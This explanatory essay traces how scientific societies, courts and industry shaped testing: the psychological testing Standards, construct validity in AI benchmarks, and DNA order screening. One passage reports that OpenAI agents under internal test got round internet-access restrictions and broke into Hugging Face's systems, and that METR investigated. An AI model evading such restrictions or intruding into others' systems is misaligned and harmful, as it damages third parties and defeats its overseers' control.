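# How professional scientific societies shape the testing of AI systems

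## What a professional society is, and how a concern becomes a routine test

A professional scientific society is an organization whose members specialize in one field, such as psychology, microbiology, radiology or artificial intelligence (AI). Elected or appointed officers run it and speak for the field. Most societies hold conferences and publish journals, many set rules of conduct for their members, and some write detailed advice on how to do the work. Part of that advice covers testing, such as which questionnaire to give a patient or how to show that an exam measures what its seller claims.

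AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models, now test their models for dangers that older professions know well. Microbiologists have views on whether a chatbot could help someone grow a pathogen, and psychologists have views on how it should answer a person who is thinking of suicide. It is hard to establish how much these professions' societies have shaped the tests, because academies, trade associations, government institutes and individual consultants also work on them, and outsiders readily credit a society with paid work done by one of its members.

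### Societies and the bodies around them

Specialists join a society by applying and paying dues, and members who volunteer do much of its work. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), for instance, fills its boards and committees with volunteers, and its highest authority is a Council.

A prominent member of a professional society does not automatically speak for it. The IEEE Computer Society's *Policies & Procedures Manual and Operations Handbooks* (2024) requires the Board of Governors to approve any position statement before anyone publishes it in the society's name, though an executive committee can approve one when the matter can't wait for the board's next meeting. The American Physical Society (APS) checks every public communication that carries its name for consistency with its mission and its other statements. So when a past president of a society advises an AI company, the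 advice is personal unless the society's governing body has approved it.

The bodies that people most often confuse with societies differ in who belongs to them and who pays.

| Body, with an example | Members | Usual income | Who speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional scientific society (American Physical Society) | Specialists in one field | Dues, journals, conferences | Officers, with the governing body's approval |
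| Academy (Royal Society) | Scientists whom the existing fellows elect for distinction | Government grants, endowment, gifts | President and council |
| Trade association (International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of DNA-making companies) | Companies | Contributions from those companies | Officers who answer to the companies |
| Standards body (International Organization for Standardization) | National standards organisations | Member fees, sales of standards | Its officers; committees vote on each standard |
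| Government institute (UK AI Security Institute) | None, only staff | Taxes | Its head, under a minister |
| Third-party evaluator (METR) | None, only staff | Donations, or fees from the developers it tests | Its management |

The line between a professional society and a trade association is not sharp. The IRS, the US tax authority, puts trade associations and professional associations in one class, "business leagues", which promote a common business interest. Many scientific societies instead have the tax status of a charity. *Recent Issues Under IRC 501(c)(6)*, a 1979 IRS text, mentions requests for advice on whether some organisations of this kind should be classed as business leagues. The doubt was reasonable, because a radiologists' society promotes both good radiology and the interests of radiologists.

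### What a society can do, and with what force

A position statement is a society's published view on an issue. It is not binding, and its influence depends on the society's reputation and on how officials, journalists and lawyers use it. A guideline is more detailed, with a panel of specialists recommending how to carry out a practice. The panel cannot force doctors to follow the guideline, but a doctor who departs from it may have to explain why to an employer, an insurer or a court.

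Ethics codes bind only members, and the heaviest penalty is normally expulsion, which does little harm in a field where people can work without belonging. Societies can also be reluctant to shame offenders. Communications of the ACM, the ACM's magazine, explained that in all but the most severe cases the aim is for violators to learn their lesson and return as useful contributors, which public disclosure can hinder. The ACM does mark plagiarised papers as such in its digital library.

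Journals and conferences let a society influence people who never joined it. To publish in them, researchers must meet the editors' conditions, which may include describing how they tested their system and who paid for the work. AI developers employ many researchers who want to publish, so this is one of the few ways a society's rules can affect work inside those companies, though only the work that the companies let them publish.

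Certification, in which a society examines a person and issues a credential, has as much influence as there is demand for the credential. If the law or most employers require it, certification determines who can work in the field. Testimony to a legislature and direct advice to a company are not binding. A company can follow only a few of a society's recommendations and doesn't have to disclose which ones.

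Advice can become law when a legislator copies it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which also acts as a standards body, writes codes for areas of engineering, and volunteers from industry and government do much of the work. The codes at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) were "only advisory", but many federal regulations and state and local laws incorporated them, which gave them great economic weight. The Court held the society liable under antitrust law for what its agents did with apparent authority, meaning while they appeared to outsiders to act for it. The ruling gave societies a legal reason, in addition to the reputational one, to control who uses their names.

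### How developers test a model, and what screening means

Before releasing a model, a developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or how it behaves. The cheapest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, anybody could compare two models using a benchmark of five hundred multiple-choice questions about laboratory virology. In red-teaming, people or other models look for a wording or a line of conversation that gets the model to do something it should refuse. An uplift study takes longer, because researchers compare how one group of people does on a task with the model's help and how another does with ordinary tools such as a search engine. The developer then reports its tests and their results in a system card, a document that usually comes out with the model, and largely decides what the card includes.

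Who runs a test matters as much as what kind of test it is. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, sorts evaluations by independence. They are first-party if the developer does them in-house, second-party if the developer hires a contractor, and third-party if an independent outsider does them. In everyday usage, any outside organisation that tests models is a third-party evaluator, even if the developer pays it. The stricter usage is useful because, as *FLARE-AI* points out, policy discussions tend to focus on in-house and contracted tests before release. Those tests leave out a much larger pool of independent researchers, who don't risk losing a contract.

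Outside evaluators also see less than a developer's staff do. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), they have mostly tested models before release through external interfaces, which tells them little about risks inside the company. In March 2026 Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit evaluator, conducted the first embedded assessment, in which evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. METR also investigated the OpenAI agents involved in an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Models under internal test had got round restrictions on internet access and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

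Specialists from other fields mostly enter this process one at a time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded developers' published safety plans, quotes a plan in which one developer promises to build internal tests "in collaboration with experts" and to have "specialized firms and academics" do red-teaming. It gave that developer 10 per cent for letting third parties vet its test methods and 25 per cent for letting them replicate its tests. A developer can keep both promises in the plan by hiring five microbiologists, without involving a professional society.

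Screening is a kind of testing that checks every item of a given type for a named risk before the item goes further. A company that makes synthetic DNA screens an order by comparing the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. If there is a match, a human reviewer examines it and may ask the customer what the sequence is for. A clinic can screen patients for depression with the PHQ-9, a widely used questionnaire with nine items, each scored from 0 to 3. A total of 10 or more commonly prompts a fuller assessment. An AI developer screens models by running the same tests on every new one and delaying its release, or adding safeguards, if a score crosses a threshold the developer set beforehand.

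Moving that line reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 DNA orders are dangerous, and that a screen catches nine in ten of the dangerous orders but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag 9 dangerous orders and about 200 harmless ones, so only about one in 23 flagged orders is dangerous. These figures are invented, but screening for rare dangers often produces this pattern. A stricter cut-off would catch the tenth dangerous order but also flag many more harmless ones. Specialists can estimate the two error rates, but their training gives them no special authority to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one dangerous order, because that depends on consequences and values. A mistake in testing an AI model can also have wider effects, because a DNA company checks each order separately, whereas a model may pass a test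 once and then talk to millions of people.

### Five steps from a worry to a routine

A specialist worry that ends as a routine test goes through five steps:

1. A specialist notices a risk.
2. The society agrees a statement about it.
3. Someone writes a test with a pass mark.
4. Others adopt the test.
5. Someone enforces it.

Real cases skip steps or take them out of order, and the "someone" is often not the society. An invented case shows how much that can matter.

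In a hypothetical society of mycologists, the scientists who study fungi, one member advises a hospital poisons unit. In one month she sees two patients who ate death caps after a chatbot told them, from photographs, that the mushrooms were edible. She writes a short report, and the society's council discusses it. Some councillors want chatbots to refuse every question about wild mushrooms, but others think this would only send foragers to worse sources. After four months they approve a sentence they can all accept: no chatbot should tell a user, from a photograph, that a wild mushroom is safe to eat.

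A developer can agree with this sentence and do nothing, because it gives them no test to run or score. So two members and a computer scientist collect 600 photographs and write ten ways of asking "can I eat this?" To pass, a model must never call a deadly species edible. A model that refused to discuss fungi would also pass, so they add 200 questions that a model should answer, such as what to do after eating a suspect mushroom, and require 90 per cent of the answers to be right. It is still unclear whether a model's performance on experts' sharp photographs predicts its performance on a forager's blurred ones. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

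One developer runs the mushroom test and prints the score in its system card. A competitor does the same with its next model to avoid looking careless. The test is now a testing norm, which means people expect developers to run it and report the result, though no law requires this. Then a new model fails, and its developer leaves the test out of the card. The mycologists can complain, but they can't expel the developer from their society because it isn't a member. Unless someone can enforce the test, developers will keep running it only while it is convenient. An app store could refuse to list products that fail, or a regulator could make passing a condition of sale.

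If the test lasts, newspapers will probably call it the mycologists' test, though the society contributed only one sentence and three people wrote the test itself. It spread because developers were competing with each other, and it stayed in use because of an app store.

### When experts get their way

Social scientists have studied this sort of influence for decades, though mostly on governments and ordinary firms. In *Introduction* (1992), the opening essay of a journal issue on experts and international policy, Haas asked when states follow specialist advice. His answer relies on the concept of an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for weighing evidence, and a practical policy project. Officials turn to such a network when they cannot tell what their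 choices will lead to, or even what their own interests are. They often recognise that uncertainty only after a crisis, although a scientific finding that reaches the news can have the same effect. Members of the network may then take posts inside the administration, where their influence can outlast the crisis.

Haas firmly distinguished professions from epistemic communities, whose members also share aims. The Keynesians within the economics profession, for example, might be an epistemic community. A professional society as a whole therefore lacks the common purpose that his account requires, and it should succeed mainly when a like-minded group inside it can use its name while decision-makers are unsure. When experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the matter. Haas also recognized that officials sometimes want experts only to endorse a decision they have already made and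 to share the blame if it goes wrong.

This account is well known, but the evidence for it is thin. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that the idea of epistemic communities had not evolved much, and that most of the research consisted of single case studies of groups of scientists. We can't tell from a case study of experts who succeeded how many similar groups failed.

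In *The iron cage revisited* (2000), a reprint of their 1983 article, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field grow so alike, and they named three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from the state and from others an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people who have the same training and meet in the same associations carry the same idea of proper practice into every organisation that hires them. On this view, a professional society spreads its practices when its members meet and when organisations hire them, so it need not persuade any chief executive. Organisations in a field should also become more similar as more of their staff belong to one profession.

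DiMaggio and Powell did not assume that practices are good because they are similar. Ten developers may each run the mushroom test because the other nine do, even if its photographs are blurred. *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (Beckert, 2010) objected that three decades of work in this tradition had focused one-sidedly on convergence and overlooked cases in which institutions grow apart. The objection applies to AI, where two developers could read the same statement and write quite different tests.

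*Theorizing Change*, by the management scholars Greenwood, Suddaby and Hinings (2002), is the study closest to the question. It follows accountants in the Canadian province of Alberta from 1977 to 1997, while the large firms changed from auditors into general business advisers. The study divides change into six stages: a jolt unsettles a field, new players appear, organisations try out local solutions, somebody "theorises" the change, it spreads, and finally people take it for granted. Theorising means naming a general failing and justifying a particular remedy for it. The study locates the influence of professional associations at this stage. They gave the profession a place to argue, represented the result to outsiders, and declared the new work proper for accountants.

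Greenwood and colleagues found that the largest member firms started the change and the two accounting institutes followed. Endorsement took almost twenty years. Advocates at first described the change as an interesting opportunity and met with indifference. They gained support once they said that the whole profession was under threat. They won the argument less by showing that the new model worked than by tying it to values that accountants already held, such as objectivity and service. Greenwood and colleagues add that resistance was modest, and that Canadian law societies came out against a similar proposal. They suggest that compulsory membership and busy committees may have made agreement easier. A society should therefore do best when powerful members already want the change, when it can name a problem that all members recognise, and when the remedy fits what they believe about their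 work.

None of these accounts fits an AI developer well. It is not a government that needs advice on how to govern. It does not belong to the mycologists' society the way an accounting firm's partners belong to their institute, and it probably employs no mycologists. Normative pressure of the kind DiMaggio and Powell described should be strongest from the societies of AI researchers, whose members staff the developers. It should be weak from societies of microbiologists or psychologists until developers hire many of them. Those professions would have to rely more on the route Haas described, in which a public shock leaves a company or a regulator unsure what to do and a group of specialists already has an agreed answer.

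## Psychological testing: societies that wrote the rules for a testing industry

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* was written by three scientific societies, the American Psychological Association (APA), the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), a society of testing specialists. American courts and state governments consult it when they judge tests of intelligence, personality and school achievement, although the companies that publish these tests in the United States do not belong to psychologists' scientific societies, and neither do most of the employers and schools that buy them.

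### From one committee to three societies

The APA set up a Committee on Test Standards in 1950 under Lee Cronbach, a specialist in mental measurement, and published its recommendations in 1954. AERA and the forerunner of NCME followed in 1955 with a counterpart for school achievement tests. A joint committee merged the two documents into the *Standards* in 1966, and the societies have revised them four times since. Camara (2014) said in the talk *Essential Guidance and Key Developments in a New Era of Testing* that the *Standards* did not begin as a response to legislation, a court decision or a regulator's need.

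A history in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* (Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, 2025) shows that the document grew from a pamphlet into a book.

| Edition | Standards | Pages | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 148 | 40 | One document replaces two |
| 1974 | 245 | 76 | Bias, cultural sensitivity, first mention of computers |
| 1985 | 180 | 98 | Validity and reliability move to the front; more on disability |
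| 1999 | 264 | 194 | Longer background text; new federal education law |
| 2014 | 240 | 230 | Fairness joins validity and reliability as a foundation |

A management committee from the three societies picks a joint committee of specialists, who write the text. Outside experts review the drafts, and the public has had three rounds of comment. According to NCME's *Testing Standards*, each society's governing body then approves the text, and income from sales goes into a fund for the next revision.

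Test publishers help write the standards. Education Week's *Testing-Standards Review Likely To Address Technical Issues* (1995) reported that the revision then under way had 225 advisers, including some from publishers, advocacy groups, universities and the federal government. Camara sat on the management committee for the 2014 edition while he was a senior vice president at ACT, which sells a college admissions test. Publishers' involvement makes the rules more likely to be practical, but it also gave publishers a chance to weaken them.

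The process is slow. The committee that Education Week described first met in 1993 and hoped to publish by early 1997, but its edition came out in 1999. The present revision began with a survey of NCME members in early 2023, and the societies named the joint committee in June 2024 (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). At AERA's 2026 meeting, AERA and NCME were still presenting proposed changes to members and asking for reactions, so the 2014 edition remains current.

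AI came up often in the survey, which drew 69 usable replies from about 1,700 invitations. Zahner and colleagues counted 24 comments that mentioned AI or automation. Members wanted rules for software that writes questions, watches candidates and scores essays. These requests all concern using AI to test people, and Zahner and colleagues describe none about testing the AI itself.

### What a test must show

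The societies' central requirement is validity. Lauress Wise, who co-chaired the 2014 committee, explained at Camara's briefing that validity is judged for each use of a test's scores, not for the test itself. A publisher who says that a score shows mastery of the school curriculum must show that the questions match the curriculum. A publisher who says that the same score predicts success at college needs a study of how students with different scores later did there. The more the result matters to people or to society, the more evidence the publisher needs, and the publisher must keep gathering evidence after the test goes on sale.

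A test is reliable if a person would get about the same score on another day, on another version of the test or from another marker. The societies treat fairness, which became a chapter of its own in 2014, as part of validity. A mathematics test written in difficult English partly measures English, so it understates what a recent immigrant knows about mathematics. Large print doesn't change the skill being tested, but reading a reading test aloud does, so the score may not be comparable with scores from the standard test. Documentation matters because a buyer can't check any of this unless the publisher states what the test is for, which people it suits and what the evidence is.

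A test can be very reliable and still be invalid for a given purpose. Suppose a warehouse gives five new forklift drivers a vocabulary test, repeats it a week later, and after six months rates how safely each one drives.

| Driver | First score | Second score | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 13 | 7 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| C | 18 | 18 | 8 |
| D | 21 | 20 | 6 |
| E | 24 | 24 | 6 |

The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, so the test is highly reliable. The first scores and the safety ratings have a correlation of exactly zero. (The numbers are invented, and five drivers would be far too few for a real study.) The warehouse learns nothing about driving from this test, but a publisher could reasonably use the same scores to pick proofreaders. A test with very low reliability can't have a near-perfect correlation with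 safety ratings, because under the usual statistical assumptions a test's correlation with any outcome can't exceed the square root of its reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.49, for example, can reach 0.7 at best.

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. To show that a test measures such a trait, they have to combine several kinds of evidence. For example, scores on a new anxiety test should correlate strongly with scores on other anxiety tests (convergent validity) and less strongly with scores on tests of something else, such as reading speed (discriminant validity).

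Zahner and colleagues credit the 1974 edition with first addressing construct validity. Kindel (2022), in *Much Ado about Test Standards in Postwar US Psychology*, traces the concept to the 1954 report by Cronbach's committee. Kindel must be right, since Cronbach and Paul Meehl published their well-known paper on construct validity in 1955. The concept AI researchers now borrow therefore came from the work of a society's committee.

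### How a voluntary document acquired legal force

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination but allows employers to use "any professionally developed ability test" as long as they do not design, intend or use it to discriminate. It was unclear whether a test qualified simply because professionals had written it.

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, relied on that reading. Until 1965 it employed Black workers at its Dan River plant only in the Labor Department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests to work in any department except Labor. One was the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a short test of general intelligence. The pass marks would have excluded about half of all high-school graduates, and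 the company had not meaningfully studied whether the tests related to the work.

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer whose test disproportionately excludes Black applicants must show that the test relates to the job, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The Court deferred to guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. Under those guidelines, an employer cannot justify a test merely by showing that someone who claims expertise in testing wrote it. The societies already asked test users for similar evidence that a test suits its particular use, but the Court took its requirement from the EEOC, and its opinion does not cite the *Standards*.

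The societies' own text entered the law four years later. According to the edited opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the paper company Albemarle required a diploma and two tests for skilled jobs, one of them again the Wonderlic. After *Griggs*, and shortly before trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist to produce the missing evidence. Government lawyers objected in the *Brief for the United States and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* that his study fell short of professionally accepted standards.

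The Court found the study inadequate, partly because the psychologist had studied experienced white employees, while the company gave the tests to inexperienced applicants, many of whom were not white. The Court observed that the EEOC's guidelines drew on the APA's standards for validation. It quoted guidance written for test manuals in the 1966 edition of the *Standards*, which said it was essential to validate a test on people in the same situation as those who would take it.

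In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which named the societies' 1974 edition as an example of the professional standards that validation should meet. The agencies themselves decided when an employer must provide the kind of evidence the societies had described how to gather. If one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer must justify the test. For example, pass rates of 60 and 40 per cent give a ratio of two-thirds, so the employer would generally have to justify the test.

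The American Psychological Association also filed an amicus brief in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust* in 1987, arguing that employers can and should validate subjective methods such as interviews, so these should not escape review under Title VII. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that such methods could face the same kind of challenge as tests, though this doesn't show that the brief persuaded it.

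Some of this legal support is now disappearing. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that on October 16, 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a final rule to withdraw the interpretive parts of its version of the guidelines, which probably include the advice on validating tests. The EEOC planned to finish the rule in November and have it take effect in January 2027. The federal personnel office and the Labor Department had already removed their versions or references to them. Withdrawal would not repeal Title VII or overturn *Griggs* and *Albemarle*, so an employer could still have to defend a test in court, but would have less official guidance on how to do so.

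### Who could punish a publisher

None of the three societies licenses tests or audits the companies that sell them, and the APA can discipline only its members. Courts did not fill this gap either. Both Supreme Court cases involved the Wonderlic, but its publisher was not a defendant in either, and the employers had to answer for the missing evidence.

The cases are therefore better evidence of neglect by buyers than by publishers. A Duke Power vice-president testified that the company introduced its requirements because it judged they would generally improve the workforce. While customers bought tests on that basis, a publisher could sell a general intelligence test without showing that it suited their jobs. *Griggs* gave careful employers a reason to ask for evidence that a test suited the job, and gave publishers who wanted their business a reason to supply some.

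Publishers can also comply only in part. The 2014 revisers identified a conflict between companies' wish to keep scoring algorithms secret and customers' need to evaluate them. A school district that buys automated essay scoring may receive a manual full of reliability figures but be unable to find out which qualities of an essay raise its score. Government customers can be careless too. A legislature that sets an early deadline for a new school test may get scores well before anyone has documented what they mean.

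The strongest remaining sanction is lost sales. Camara said that nearly all state assessment programmes cite the *Standards*, though a citation doesn't prove compliance. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003) condensed them for people who choose tests for state jobs, so buyers who have read it know what to ask for.

### Construct validity reaches AI benchmarks

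Individual researchers brought ideas from psychological testing into AI. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argued that many computer systems try to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. The designers use a stand-in, such as past arrests for future crime, and unfairness often results when the stand-in differs from what it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach proposed that computer scientists check such systems with the social sciences' tests of reliability and construct validity.

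Four years later, in *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how well the makers of language-model benchmarks did this. The researchers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed them to 2,189 by keyword search, and used a language model to discard most of the irrelevant ones. A team of 29 specialists in machine learning and language processing then read the remaining papers and kept 445 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded what its makers wanted to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what they concluded.

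Benchmark makers defined the quality they were measuring in 78.2 per cent of cases, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The *Standards* require evidence of construct validity for every test, but only 53.4 per cent of the benchmarks came with any, even though the reviewers accepted an argument that the design reflected what users want.

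Bean and colleagues show that reusing competition questions in a benchmark can seem sensible but mislead. Competition organisers who forbid calculators pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so their questions are a poor test of how a model handles large numbers. Their proposed remedies include first defining the quality being measured, sampling questions deliberately, checking whether the model saw the questions in training, and analysing its errors.

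The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded only 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, so it doesn't show whether developers' private tests are better or worse.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), including Jacobs and Wallach, used model scores to test whether benchmarks work, which counting arguments for validity does not establish. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that had formatting problems or hardly separated the models, and compared how the remaining benchmarks ranked the models. Two benchmarks that measure the same quality should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and benchmarks that measure different qualities should agree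 less (discriminant validity).

Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks ranked the models so similarly that they could hardly count as measuring separate qualities, but safety benchmarks that shared a label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often agreed only weakly. In one analysis, a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

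The most practical finding by Desai and colleagues is that models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. In a typical BBQ question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report with a new commercial model, so an improvement may show that the model reasons better and leave its bias unknown.

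These results should be read with caution. Weak agreement among safety benchmarks does not necessarily mean that they are bad, because "bias" may cover several distinct things. Strong agreement among capability benchmarks may come from a general ability that raises all scores, since Desai and colleagues did not remove its effect from the analysis. Some labels did fit what the benchmarks measured. For example, a benchmark of over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests, agreed much more closely with other over-refusal benchmarks than with any capability benchmark.

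### Statisticians and the missing error bars

Members of the Royal Statistical Society's AI Task Force pointed out in Significance, the society's magazine, that benchmark scores rarely come with an estimate of their uncertainty and do not necessarily carry over to other tasks. They want a new profession responsible for evaluating models before and after deployment. The article gives their opinion and is not a position statement of the society.

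If a model answers 80 per cent of 500 randomly sampled questions correctly, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way. A second model that scores 82 per cent may be no better, though comparing the two question by question could give a more precise answer. Bean and colleagues found that only 16 per cent of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even a correct margin of error accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled, so it would not show that BBQ accuracy partly measures reasoning.

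### How far the analogy goes

Much of the *Standards* applies to AI models with little change. A developer can state what a score is for, show evidence for that use, repeat the test with reworded questions, and demand more evidence when a wrong answer would be dangerous. The warning in *Albemarle* against validating a test on the wrong people also has a counterpart in AI testing, because a safety result from single questions may not hold for the same model in a long conversation.

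The statistical methods transfer less easily to AI models. Psychologists calibrate a test on thousands of people who took it separately. Desai and colleagues had 53 models from 31 families, and models in the same family are too similar to count as independent cases. Interpreting a score also requires assumptions about the test taker. Someone who passes a medical licensing exam can usually do many related things that the exam omits, because human skills tend to develop together, but a model that passes may have seen the questions in training. The chapter on test takers' rights doesn't obviously apply to anyone when a model takes the test, and fairness becomes mainly a matter of how the model treats its users.

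The largest difference is that an AI developer can fill roles that were separate in *Griggs*. There, a publisher wrote the test, an employer used it, applicants took it, and a court could ask the employer for evidence. An AI developer can write the benchmark, build the model being tested, choose which scores to publish and decide what they mean. No US federal law gives the developer a duty like the employer's in *Griggs* to show that a benchmark measures what matters for the intended use.

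The societies' ideas have nevertheless reached at least one developer's staff, by the route DiMaggio and Powell would expect. Wallach works at Microsoft Research, and Meera Desai did part of her study there as an intern. This is evidence of influence on research, but it is far from showing that a developer has changed how it tests a model before release or has cited the *Standards* as a reason for doing so.

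## Screening orders for synthetic DNA: from a newspaper test to federal policy

Unlike the psychologists' testing standards, which their societies wrote, the rules for screening synthetic DNA came from the companies that sell it and later from the US government. In November 2026, the government decided that scientists with federal grants may buy only from suppliers that screen orders. Biologists had raised the risk long before, and their concern eventually led to a required test, but no professional scientific society took any of the main steps.

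| Date | Who acted | What they did | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2006 | The Guardian, a British newspaper | Bought a fragment of smallpox DNA | Nobody |
| December 2006 | US biosecurity advisory board | Recommended compulsory screening | Nobody |
| 3 November 2009 | Association of five German firms | Finished a code of conduct | Firms that signed |
| 19 November 2009 | Five of the largest suppliers | Announced a rival protocol | Their own consortium |
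| October 2010 | US health department | Issued guidance | Nobody |
| April 2024 | White House | Made screening a condition of research funding, from 2025 | Federally funded buyers |
| May 2025 | President Trump | Ordered a replacement within 90 days | Federal agencies |
| June 2026 | Two think tanks | Organised an open letter to Congress | Nobody |
| 5 November 2026 | White House | Issued a national policy with penalties | Federally funded buyers and their suppliers |

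### What a supplier checks

A researcher who wants a gene orders it by pasting its sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, into a supplier's website. The supplier builds the molecule and mails it. In principle, somebody could order the genes of a dangerous virus this way without having a sample of it. Scientists in New York showed this was possible in 2002, when they made working poliovirus from its known sequence and short pieces of DNA that anyone could buy.

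A supplier that screens orders compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. It also checks whether the customer and their institution exist, whether either is on a list of banned buyers, and whether anything looks odd, such as a post office box in place of a laboratory's address. A sequence match may not indicate danger, because harmless and dangerous microbes share many "housekeeping" genes. After a person reviews the order, the supplier fills it, investigates further or refuses it, and may report a suspicious customer to the police.

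Most flagged orders have an innocent explanation. *Double-Edged DNA* (Tucker 2010, Issues in Science and Technology) described an order that Blue Heron, an American supplier, received in July 2009. A Japanese government laboratory wanted 30 per cent of the genome of Lujo virus, a haemorrhagic fever virus discovered less than a year earlier. The order covered two genes for the virus's coat, presumably for a vaccine, and Blue Heron filled it after a review. By then the company had reviewed many matches without finding a customer with malicious intent.

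That record could mean that screening deters criminals or that there are none to deter. DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall (2017), in *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited*, listed basic questions that nobody had answered, including how many orders suppliers flag and whether checking the customer achieves much the same as checking the sequence.

### Seventy-eight letters of smallpox

A few suppliers began to screen orders after the anthrax letters of 2001, and in 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that all of them should. According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, academics and company staff met in Berkeley in May 2006 at the Synthetic Biology 2.0 conference. Some of them proposed recommending that suppliers screen orders and report suspicious ones, but the meeting never formally voted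 on the proposal. The specialists had noticed the risk but had not agreed on a statement, which is the second of the five steps from a worry to a routine.

The Guardian made the question public a few weeks later. Its science correspondent invented a company and had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. Morton (2006) reported in *Newspaper investigation highlights bioterror fears* that the supplier, VH Bio, had not screened the sequence. The piece was 78 letters long, out of about 185,000 in the whole genome, and the correspondent had consulted scientists to make it as safe as possible. VH Bio's chairman told The Register (2006) that the chances of producing the virus from it were "infinitesimal". He was right about the fragment, but the newspaper argued that a terrorist could order consecutive stretches and glue them together. It conceded that this would take a laboratory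 and PhD-level staff.

Suppliers who did screen generally skipped orders under 100 letters, because such short sequences match too many harmless ones. The Guardian had found a gap that the industry already knew about. Epstein and colleagues think companies probably took the story as a warning about publicity as much as about terrorism. That summer seven suppliers formed a consortium, which later agreed with the FBI on how to report suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and gradually stopped working.

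In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended mandatory common screening standards for suppliers. It also wanted federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that complied. Officials chose voluntary guidelines instead. According to Tucker, they feared that binding rules would impede research, put American suppliers at a disadvantage abroad and go out of date as the technology changed.

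On Haas's account of expert influence, a public shock and a panel of specialists made the moment look promising. But the specialists had only part of an answer. The board reported that scientists did not agree on which sequences counted as dangerous or how best to look for them, so companies had to settle the details.

### The dispute over human review

Five German firms formed a trade association, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), in 2007. Its code of conduct took a year and a half to write. Under the code, software compares each order with known sequences, and "a molecular biologist or similar subject matter expert" assesses any match (quoted in Lok, *Gene-makers put forward security standards*). An expert's time is expensive, and because the price of DNA was falling quickly, the reviewer's salary took a growing share of each sale.

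In mid-2009 the two largest makers of synthetic genes, DNA2.0 of California and GeneArt of Germany, proposed screening orders by computer, without expert review. The computer would check every order against a list of dangerous sequences, which the companies would keep up to date. This would be fast and cheap, but it would miss dangerous sequences that weren't on the list, while a biologist can notice that an unlisted gene looks like a close relative of a toxin. The plan met strong resistance because it was weaker than the screening many firms already did, and its supporters had backed off by September.

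Human review prevailed largely because it was already normal. Lok noted that the IASB's code mostly reflected common practice. DNA2.0 and GeneArt were asking the industry to adopt a security measure that was weaker than its existing practice.

GeneArt and Blue Heron also declined to sign the IASB's code, because it left technical decisions to a group of experts who would not answer directly to the companies. On 19 November 2009, sixteen days after the IASB finished its code, GeneArt, DNA2.0, Blue Heron, Integrated DNA Technologies and GenScript announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). The five founders together held more than 80 per cent of the world market for synthetic genes. Their protocol required a human expert to review any sequence that the software associated with a pathogen.

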